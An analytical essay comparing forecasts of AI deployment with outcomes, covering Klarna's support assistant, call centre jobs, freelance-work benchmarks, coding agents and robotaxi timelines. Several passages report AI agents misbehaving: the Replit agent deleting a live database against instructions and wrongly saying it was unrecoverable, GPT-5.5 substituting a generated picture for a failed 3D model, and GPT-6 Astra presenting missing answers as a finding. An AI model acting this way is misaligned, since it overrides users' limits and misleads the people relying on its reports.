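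The assistant was probably handling mostly short, simple conversations. If 700 agents each work 160 hours a month, they have just under three minutes for each of 2.3 million conversations. Agents can handle several chats at once, which would explain part of the gap between three minutes and 11. But Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. He called it "a filter to get to customer support" (Fortune, 2025), though he praised it for not making things up.

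Such a filter avoids most expensive errors. It also makes satisfaction scores for chatbots and staff hard to compare, because staff handled the harder problems.

Klarna accurately forecast that the assistant would improve its profit by about $40 million in 2024. The company later reported cost savings of $39 million for the year in its stock market filing, according to The Information, which described this as little for a company that talked so much about AI. By then, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was making much larger claims. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had stopped hiring and that he had used an AI-generated version of himself to present its results, to show that AI could eventually replace all jobs.

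In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the cost-cutting had gone too far. *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (The Star, 2025) reported that the company would recruit people so that customers could always speak to a person. The change was smaller than the headlines implied. The pilot began with two agents, and Klarna eventually wanted its recruits to replace the "few thousand" agents it employed through outside contractors, not the AI assistant. March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski soon clarified his remarks.

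The share of chats the assistant closed is a poor measure of how much work remained. The filing credited the assistant with the work of more than 800 people. If "a few thousand" outsourced agents means 3,000 working full-time, the assistant did only about a fifth of the total work, even though it handled two thirds of the chats. This estimate is rough because some of those agents may have worked part-time or answered phones.

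In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. But CX Dive (2025) reported that Klarna's customer service and operations had cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told CX Dive that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". She said customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off experienced service staff.

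The rise in costs is consistent with the claimed savings, because Klarna's revenue had also risen by 26%. Its active users had risen by 32%, so service costs per user fell by about 10%, which is worthwhile but far less than full automation would save.

Klarna (2026) reported in February that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022 while its revenue had grown by 104%. The headcount probably excludes outsourced agents, so it doesn't show how many people still answer customers. In its latest results, published in November, Klarna (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $1.009 billion, up 12% from a year earlier, and a net loss of $65 million, down from $95 million. These results are a poor guide to how well the assistant works, since provisions for bad loans alone came to about $200 million.

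### Firms that cut staff

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer mistake. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of a new voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching staff. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports instead that calls were increasing, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones.

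The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to think it no longer needed the jobs. It let the affected workers choose between staying and taking a payout. The union had an interest in its version, but the bank's admission supports the main point. A bot can answer thousands of calls without reducing the work left for staff if total calls rise or callers still need a person afterwards.

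Other companies have cut support staff without publicly reversing the cuts. Salesforce, a business software company, cut 4,000 support jobs (Fortune, 2026). It sells AI agents for customer service, so it has a reason to present the cuts as a success. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that TP, one of the largest call centre operators, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions. The chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%.

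Reversals are more newsworthy than staff cuts that last, so well-known cases such as the bank's may make automation seem to fail more often than it does.

### What people still do

Klarna says AI handles "the easy stuff" and people handle "the moments that matter", CX Dive reported. Leggett likewise expects simple inquiries to be fully automated and more nuanced ones to go to staff.

Reliability is part of the reason some customer service work went back to staff. Unusual problems are harder to solve, and mistakes on them are often expensive. For example, when a customer reports a stolen card, someone may need to work out which payments were fraudulent, and the bank can lose money if it believes a false claim. Better models should gradually take over more of these cases.

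But some contacts would stay with people even if the bot never made a mistake. Siemiatkowski justified the return to human agents by arguing that customers should always have the choice. Companies may also want a person to decide when to bend a rule, because if a bot granted an exception to everyone who described a hardship, many more customers would start describing one.

eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers* reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 85% of customer service leaders said they were giving human agents more responsibilities as AI reduced the number of contacts. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how well the change worked.

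### Call centre jobs

By October 2026, global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to the workforce data company Revelio Labs. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, and the latest drop was the steepest. It had not fallen year on year in any of the previous 62 quarterly readings. The decline began in rich countries.

In middle-income countries, call centre employment rose in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared. It has since stalled or declined, while other office jobs have kept growing. The timing fits the spread of AI chatbots, and a general slump in office work doesn't explain the change.

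Fewer jobs don't necessarily mean that bots are working unsupervised. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a study in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. A company with that gain could handle the same number of issues in 13% fewer working hours, with a person still dealing with every customer.

The Philippines, one of the main centres of outsourced customer service, is still adding jobs. Its contact centre and business process firms reported about 60,000 more workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) cites the industry association's view that AI is helping to create new kinds of work. The association has an interest in saying so, and its total includes office work as well as call handling.

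Both trends can occur together if companies are moving the remaining work to cheaper countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI may be making it easier to trade labour across borders by reducing language barriers. Cheap labour also weakens the case for automation, because a bot saves less by replacing a $2 call than a $10 call.

The Philippine gain is small beside the global loss. Gartner estimated in 2022 that the world had about 17 million contact centre agents. A 5.3% decline would be about 900,000 jobs, or 15 times the Philippine gain. Growth in the Philippines may also be slowing. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the industry's revenue is still rising but it is adding jobs more slowly. As The Straits Times points out, hiring might have been stronger without AI, though the threat of American restrictions on offshore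 call centres could also discourage it.

### Forecasts against outcomes

People were predicting the end of call centres long before ChatGPT. L.E.K. Consulting's *Why Call Centers Will Not Disappear as Soon as You Think* describes a virtual agent, launched by IBM in 2016, that would start by assisting operators and could in theory replace them. The forecast in its title has held up well.

More recent forecasts have had mixed results.

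| Forecast | Target date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2022: AI will automate one in ten agent interactions and cut labour costs by $80 billion | 2026 | The saving was probably smaller |
| Klarna, 2024: its assistant will improve profit by $40 million | 2024 | $39 million in cost savings |
| Gartner, 2025: AI will resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a person | 2029 | Not yet due |
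| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2025: customer support jobs will be "totally gone" | None | Millions of people still do them |
| Philippine outsourcing industry: 2.5 million workers | 2028 | About 1.9 million in 2025, and a best-case target of 2.14 million |

Gartner's figure of $80 billion in savings looks too high. If all the savings came from the 900,000 lost jobs, each job would have had to cost about $89,000 a year, far more than most call centre workers earn. Some savings come from jobs that companies never created, but including those probably wouldn't close the gap.

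In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) compares Altman's forecast with the growth in the Philippines. The forecast can't be proved wrong because it has no date, but it would have been a badly wrong guide to staffing in 2025 or 2026.

Some forecasts erred the other way. The Philippine industry's original target required growth of 9.6% a year from 2025, but the industry reported 3.7% that year. In the United States, Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* cites a count of about 2.6 million customer contact workers in 2025, already below the official projection for 2034. Simple AI sells automation to contact centres, and the count and the projection may not cover the same workers, but the official forecast may well have been too cautious about job losses.

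Companies automated simple contacts quickly, in Klarna's case within a month. It was a mistake to treat this as evidence that full replacement was close, because the remaining contacts took more work and included most of the expensive errors. Gartner's forecast that AI will resolve 80% of issues by 2029 covers only common ones. If common issues make up 70% of contacts, that would be 56% of the total, a smaller share than Klarna said its assistant was already handling in 2024.

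## General-purpose agents: forecasts for 2025 and what followed

In early 2025, AI companies were promising agents that could operate a computer and do almost any kind of office work, a much broader role than customer service. Cal Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* cites a January blog post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that 2025 might bring the first agents to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, the company's product chief, soon added that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

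Altman had written that this "may" happen. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported that it "will", and Axios summed up Weil's remarks by calling 2025 the year of AI agents. Altman's forecast is hard to score because he hedged it so much, but many people heard a version without the hedge.

In October 2025, Karpathy disputed the blunter forecast that this would be the year of agents, telling Patel it would be the decade of agents instead. Coacci (2025) reported in Fortune that Karpathy used coding agents himself but found them "cognitively lacking" and thought it would take about ten years to work through their problems. He listed problems including poor computer use and an inability to remember what a user had told them.

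Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "agent". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he commented on the interview. He uses the word for a model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, which coding agents were doing in 2025. Karpathy meant something a company could hire like an employee or intern.

### Freelance projects

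The best test of Karpathy's kind of agent is the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with the data company Scale AI. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The projects cover 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each.

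The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Three people compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and a majority decides whether it meets the same standard. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Two evaluators who each independently rejected a random 97% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time, so the reported rate is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it appears.

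In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2.1% and GPT-5 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the failures were below professional quality and 36% were incomplete or malformed.

Scores then rose quickly. The middle rows of the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last three come from Anthropic's comparison at the launch of Fable 5.2 in November 2026, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

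| Agent | Projects completed to a professional standard | Approximate number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

The best score doubled about every three months, though it can double only once more before it nears its ceiling. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the setup for its tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It gave each agent a desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the work until it was good enough or the budget ran out.

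A score of 41.3% is less than a quarter of one nine, so nobody could leave this work to an agent unchecked, but it may still be worth trying the agent first. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much and saved $600 when it succeeded, Fable 5 would save an average of $95 per attempt, and the client would lose money. At 41.3%, the average saving would be $248, leaving $98 to pay for checking. The real margin could be larger, since Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic cut its price per token by 20% with the new model.

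But the client has to be able to recognise bad work. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver pictures of it. The 3D model it built was malformed, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. A client who looked only at the picture could easily have accepted the work.

Using another AI to check the work doesn't solve this yet. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it to match human verdicts on earlier agents. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the agents well but gave the newest ones pass rates two to three times too high. Judging the work properly requires opening the files in professional software, which agents are still bad at.

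Even a perfect score would not mean that agents could replace freelancers entirely. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and self-contained, whereas much of a real job is working out what the client wants. So far AI seems to be changing the freelance market rather than eliminating it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, though both companies have an interest in that conclusion.

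### Computer use and office work

Weil's forecast depended on agents that could operate a computer through its screen. OpenAI launched Operator, its first agent of this kind, in January 2025 and reported that it completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. People score about 72%. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Agents therefore caught up with people in about a year on this benchmark, whose results a program can check.

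The same model, Opus 4.6, completed only 4.2% of the freelance projects. Producing work that a client would pay for is much harder than changing a setting in a spreadsheet program.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

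GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An employer who trusted the report would have been misled, and the mistake would have been hard to spot without checking the experiment's setup.

Epoch repeated the exercise in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It tested six newer models, including the two in the title, and none met the employee standard.

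These results slightly understate what agents can do for Epoch. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed once agents can do them, agents will keep failing the test even as they improve.

### Agents for consumers

Operator could fill in forms and make bookings in early 2025, but OpenAI had trained it to ask the user before submitting an order or sending an email. The agents of late 2026 have more freedom. OpenAI launched its Dots in September for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through any accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

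Their main rival is Meta's Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). People clearly want such agents, but the number of accounts doesn't show what users let the agents do on their own.

User approval can greatly reduce how reliable a shopping agent has to be. Suppose an agent saves someone $5 worth of time by booking a hotel, and a wrong, non-refundable booking costs $300. Without approval, the agent has to be right 98.4% of the time to be worth using. If the user spends 50 cents' worth of time checking the details before paying and catches nine errors in ten, the agent only has to be right 87% of the time. If the user can return a purchase free of charge, the loss from an error, L, is close to zero and approval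 hardly matters.

### Why coding moved first

Programmers were using agents heavily while other office workers were still mostly experimenting. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* that by September 2026 OpenAI's coding agents were logging 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday at the company. The figure doesn't measure how much of that work was useful, but OpenAI would be unlikely to pay for it if little of it were.

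Software development had most of the necessary protections before agents arrived. A programmer submits a change, automated tests run on it within minutes, and a colleague reads it before it goes into the product. If the change causes trouble later, someone can restore the old version. An agent that is often wrong can still be useful here because most of its mistakes only mean that it has to try again.

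Tests also help improve the agents. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can score millions of attempts automatically, so coding and mathematics have improved fastest. Automatic checking therefore lowered the success rate that agents needed and also raised the rate they achieved.

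*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence that review and testing held up under the extra load, at least against errors serious enough for someone to undo the change.

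It is weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done, because developers under orders to produce more can split their work into smaller changes. If the number of changes doubled and the share reverted stayed the same, the firm also had to revert about twice as many. Faults that developers repair with a new change, instead of reverting the old one, aren't counted as reverts.

### The Replit deletion

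The protections cover code, but coding agents can also act on live systems. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit and had told it to make no further changes without permission. According to his posts on X, it still deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

The agent deleted the data without a prior test or review by a colleague. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. The deletion was reversible only because a backup existed, and a user who believed the agent would have lost the data.

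Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent could no longer reach real data while experimenting. This fix did not require a better model. It also suggests that the two cases are compatible, because an agent with the same error rate can be safe to use on code but dangerous with the password to a live database.

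### Work that needs judgement

Most office work has no equivalent of a software test. A manager may not find out for a year whether a research direction was a good choice, and two competent managers may disagree even then. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but do worse on tasks that need judgement.

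In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of METR's work. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful. A design may be competent without being worth running, but the mismatch also shows how much a score for judgement depends on what the raters are asked.

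Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that require judgement to remain hard to establish, because experts have to grade each attempt by hand. When METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, it had ten business days of access and used five tasks, one of them a set of rated conceptual arguments. These results are too few to establish a reliable trend, and forecasters who rely on the well-measured coding trend are assuming that judgement will follow it.

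Progress may have been slower because the tasks lack clear feedback, or because the tasks themselves are harder. The freelance projects give some support to the first explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that projects that took professionals longer were no harder for agents. In minutes, agents finished some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music. Judging a drawing also takes taste, though, so differences in feedback can't be the whole explanation.

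### Were the sceptics right?

The forecasts for 2025 mostly overpredicted deployment. An agent that fails 97.5% of freelance projects has not joined the workforce in any sense an employer would recognise. Coding is a large exception, and it partly supports Altman's forecast, which was only about the first agents and did not say they would do every kind of work.

The technology also advanced more slowly in 2025 than some optimists expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting agents to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by that August. GPT-5's time horizon at that success rate was 2 hours 17 minutes. Agents passed eight hours about six months later, so this forecast was early by months, whereas driverless car forecasts were typically early by years.

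In 2026, the cautious forecasts failed instead. On 14 January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the time horizon would likely be 24 hours at the end of the year. By 5 March she thought this was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and she now expected more than 100 hours by December.

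METR's latest figure is 27 hours, close to her first forecast, which was less of a mistake than it seemed in March. The figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so it doesn't show that her second forecast was wrong.

The 2.5% score was a very poor guide to freelance work in 2026. Sceptics who claimed more narrowly that agents could not do a whole office job without supervision are still right. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but says it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also says its failures are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. They are presumably also harder for a supervisor to catch.

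Karpathy's ten-year forecast runs to 2035, so one year of fast progress can't refute it, but that progress makes the full ten years look less likely. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which is close to Karpathy's definition of an agent. But OpenAI made that judgment itself, and its models still do worse on its employees' real tasks than on benchmarks.

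## How forecasters mistake a demonstration for a product

After one perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, Karpathy was convinced that the product was very close. Forecasts like this go wrong in several ways, and a forecaster who avoids one error can still make the others.

### Progress on the wrong scale

Suppose a system's success rate rises from zero to 90% in two years, but the system needs 99.99% to be usable. It has gained 3.75 percentage points a month, so at that rate it would gain the remaining 9.99 points and be ready in less than three months. But getting from 90% to 99.99% can also be counted as adding three nines to the one it already has. If each takes two years, as the first did, the wait is six years.

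The six-year estimate changes under other assumptions. If growing investment makes each further nine take half as long as the one before, the wait is 21 months. If failures follow Hutter's model with a = 2 and the developer's exposure doubles every year, the wait is about 20 years.

The rate of recent improvement helps to choose between these possibilities. The distance Cruise's test cars drove between takeovers rose by 1.4 nines from 2016 to 2017, by 0.6 the next year and by 0.4 the year after, where each nine is a tenfold increase. Anyone who had plotted the distances in nines would have seen the slowdown as soon as the 2018 figures came out.

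Counting nines understates progress when success rates are low. The best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, a gain of only about a fifth of a nine. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are a useful measure at both low and high success rates. The best agent's odds rose 27-fold over those 13 months, and near 100% a tenfold rise in the odds is almost exactly one nine.

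### One good run

A single clean run is very weak evidence of reliability. It shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5%, because a system with a lower rate would succeed less than one time in 20. Ten clean runs in a row raise that minimum to 74%.

A company can choose which run to show in a demonstration, so a robot that usually fails can appear to work. A robot that succeeds one time in five has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

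Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, applies this suspicion to humanoid robots. He writes that companies publish videos of robots handling objects on their own, but that someone operates the robot remotely in every in-person demonstration. The robots dance and somersault on hard floors, using moves practised for exactly those surfaces. These demonstrations don't show how a robot would respond to a towel on the floor. Brooks has a competing interest because his company makes wheeled robots, but he also quotes founders of humanoid companies who say their machines are not yet useful products.

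### Half the time

METR's time horizons can lead to a similar mistake, because readers may take the length of task a model completes 50% of the time for the length it can complete reliably. If public models have a 27-hour horizon, the length of task they complete 99% of the time is about 23 minutes, assuming the chance of failing at each moment stays constant through the task. If that chance falls as the task goes on, as Hamilton has it, the length is about a minute and a half.

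Cotra reports raw counts from METR's earlier suite, which included 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A headline based on the 14 could say that AI can do about three quarters of such tasks. A company that needed the same result every time could have handed over only the four, and only if it had known in advance which ones they were.

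### What counts as driverless

Many forecasts leave out where a system will work and who will be watching it. A crowd forecasting tournament that the Wharton School ran with the forecasting company Good Judgment in 2017 and 2018 shows how much this matters. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018) reports the results of 17 questions, including whether Waymo would launch "a driverless transportation service open to the public" before July 2018.

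Under the question's rules, a service for the invited members of Waymo's Early Rider programme counted as open to the public. An employee could also be in the car, but not in the driver's seat. The crowd's forecast started at about 75%, then dropped to 15% and stayed there until the organisers resolved the question as yes on 13 March 2018.

Waymo opened driverless rides to its ordinary customers 31 months later. The crowd was therefore wrong under the rules but right about the service that the question's wording suggests. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Under this rule, a 15% forecast scored 0.72, but it would have scored 0.02 if the organisers had required an ordinary public service.

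Kapoor and colleagues attribute the low forecast to worries about liability, public mistrust and the technology itself. They also report that nearly everyone either gave a probability above 80% or was very confident the answer was no. Differences in how closely people read the rules would likely produce this split, but so could real disagreement about Waymo.

The same crowd could also be too optimistic. It gave General Motors a 70% chance of testing a self-driving car in New York City by April 2018. Tests with a backup driver would have counted, but GM ran no tests there by then.

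Published forecasts of driverless cars were often even vaguer. In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues reviewed American forecasts made up to September 2022. Some forecasts concerned what the technology could do, others when people could buy it, and others its market share. Many didn't specify a level of automation, so the reviewers had to infer it from context. They found that none of the dates for mass deployment had been met, and that companies were more optimistic than researchers and public bodies.

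Repetition also made the forecasts look better supported than they were. The reviewers found 100 articles and reports that gave a timeline, but most cited someone else's. They traced the citations and ended up with 43 sources of original predictions. Their sample of company forecasts was less systematic because it came from news articles and press releases.

### Every task or every job

Small changes in a question can move experts' answers by decades. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results. The group asked when each of 39 specific tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to.

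Some forecasts describe demonstration-level capability at best. For example, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. This forecast doesn't cover how often the website would lose a payment, or whether a shop would use it before a programmer had checked the code.

The survey also asked two questions about human-level performance in general, each to a different group of respondents.

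| Question | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| When could unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people? | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The experts were told in both questions to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap between their answers is not an estimate of the delay between capability and deployment. Because an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

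Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, though the gap was also more than 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, then named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a real job may remind people of its rare and awkward parts, which they may overlook when asked about "every task". If so, the later date for occupations accounts better for reliability, but the survey didn't test this.

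Another change in wording doubled the predicted time until machines could do every task. Respondents who named the year when the chance of this would reach 50% gave an average answer 17 years away. For those who instead gave the probability for particular years, the 50% point was 34 years away. A forecast that changes this much with the form of the question can't support a precise deployment date.

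*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer panel that defines reliability explicitly. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel's 339 experts every month. The experts choose among three scenarios for AI in 2030, in which a system counts as having a capability only if it performs about as reliably as people who do the work professionally. In the slowest scenario, AI can handle about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Under this definition, that should mean AI handles about half of the jobs dependably, rather than succeeding half the time on any of them.

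The scenarios also bundle many predictions together, which makes them hard to read as forecasts of any one product. The two faster ones both include robotaxis that can go anywhere a human driver can, and the experts gave those two scenarios a combined probability of 72%. But the panel will vote in 2030 for whichever scenario fits best overall, so this isn't a 72% forecast for such robotaxis. In the fastest scenario the cars are also 99.9% safer than human drivers, and confirming that for deaths would take about 270 billion miles of driving without a fatality.

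### Driverless rides in 2030

The same panel answered a much clearer question about what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in autonomous vehicles. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 20% for 2030, while the public's median was 12%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Goldman Sachs expects robotaxis to have about 8% of the market that year.

The panel's question counts vehicles at Level 4 or above on the car industry's scale of automation. A Level 4 car needs no human intervention while driving itself, but it may be limited to certain places and conditions. Unlike the 2018 question, the panel's question excludes cars that depend on an employee inside, but it doesn't mention remote advice. The organisers count Waymo's cars as Level 4, whereas Brooks thinks cars that call on remote staff fall short of Level 4. On his reading, today's share would be close to zero.

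The organisers will settle the question mainly from companies' financial reports, and will consult at least three outside experts if those aren't good enough. They estimated a starting share of 0.27% for late 2024 by dividing about 36,000 Waymo rides a day by 13.6 million ride-hailing trips. (The Waymo figure is actually from April 2025, so the true share in 2024 was probably lower.)

Half a million rides a week in November 2026 would give Waymo a share of about 0.5% if the total number of trips hasn't changed. The table shows how fast rides would have to grow from there.

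| Forecast | Share in 2030 | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 20% | 9 months |
| Public | 12% | 11 months |
| Goldman Sachs | about 8% | 12 to 13 months |

Waymo's weekly rides took about 19 months to double from their April 2025 level. If they kept doubling at that pace, the share would be about 3% at the end of 2030. For any of the three forecasts to come true, growth would have to speed up or other companies would have to contribute a lot.

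The number of cars is another check on these forecasts. Goldman Sachs expects about 35,000 robotaxis in 2030. For those cars to provide 8% of today's trips, each would have to give 31 rides a day, nearly twice Waymo's average in November. To reach the experts' forecast of 20% would take 140,000 to 170,000 cars at the rates of rides per car Waymo achieved this year. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

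So the experts' 20% looks too high, but not absurdly so, because the company's fleet could grow much faster once it has a cheaper car. McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a survey of other people who work on autonomous vehicles, found that expected timelines had slipped by one to two years since 2023, and that respondents now expected large-scale use of robotaxis around the world in 2030.

### Errors in the other direction

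People who have learned to distrust demonstrations can become too pessimistic, for example by assuming that every use needs many nines of reliability. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a doctor, even though it misses more than one case in ten. A forecaster who had applied the standards of driving to medicine earlier that year would have ruled it out.

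Another mistake is to assume that progress can't speed up. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows that even someone who sees this risk can underestimate it. The long-run trend in time horizons implied slightly less than 20 hours by then. She suspected that the trend was getting faster, but raised her median only to 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. A new model then more than doubled the longest horizon in two and a half months. She soon called her forecast much too conservative and published the original numbers beside the correction, which few forecasters do.

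Her correction may have been a larger error than her first forecast. METR's latest figure is close to that first forecast, although it was measured on harder tasks. Forecasters who have just been surprised can easily mistake one jump for a new trend.

A third way to be too pessimistic is to decide that a narrow deployment doesn't count. Waymo's San Francisco service arrived about eight years before Brooks's earliest date, but he doesn't score it as a plain miss. He has added a category for achievements that look like what he predicted but depend on people whose role the companies don't fully disclose. His 2018 prediction didn't say how much remote help was allowed, and adding the condition afterwards makes it hard for him to be wrong.

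### Separate dates for separate stages

Brooks nevertheless has a good defence against mistaking a demonstration for a product, which is to predict a separate date for each. He argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming one speed for all of them. These are some of his predictions from 1 January 2018, each giving the earliest year he thought possible.

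| | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can get around almost any American home | Lab demonstration, 2026 | Expensive product, 2030 | Affordable product, 2035 |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration, 2025 | In use, 2028 | None given |
| Driverless taxis | Fixed stops in one major city, 2021 | Ten major cities, 2025 | 50 of the 100 biggest cities, 2028 |

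A forecaster who sets a separate date for each stage can learn from an early miss. By January 2026 Brooks had seen no robot that could carry a parcel those last ten yards, so he dropped his 2028 date and now expects no such product this decade. With a single date for "delivery robots", he would have had nothing to check until 2028.

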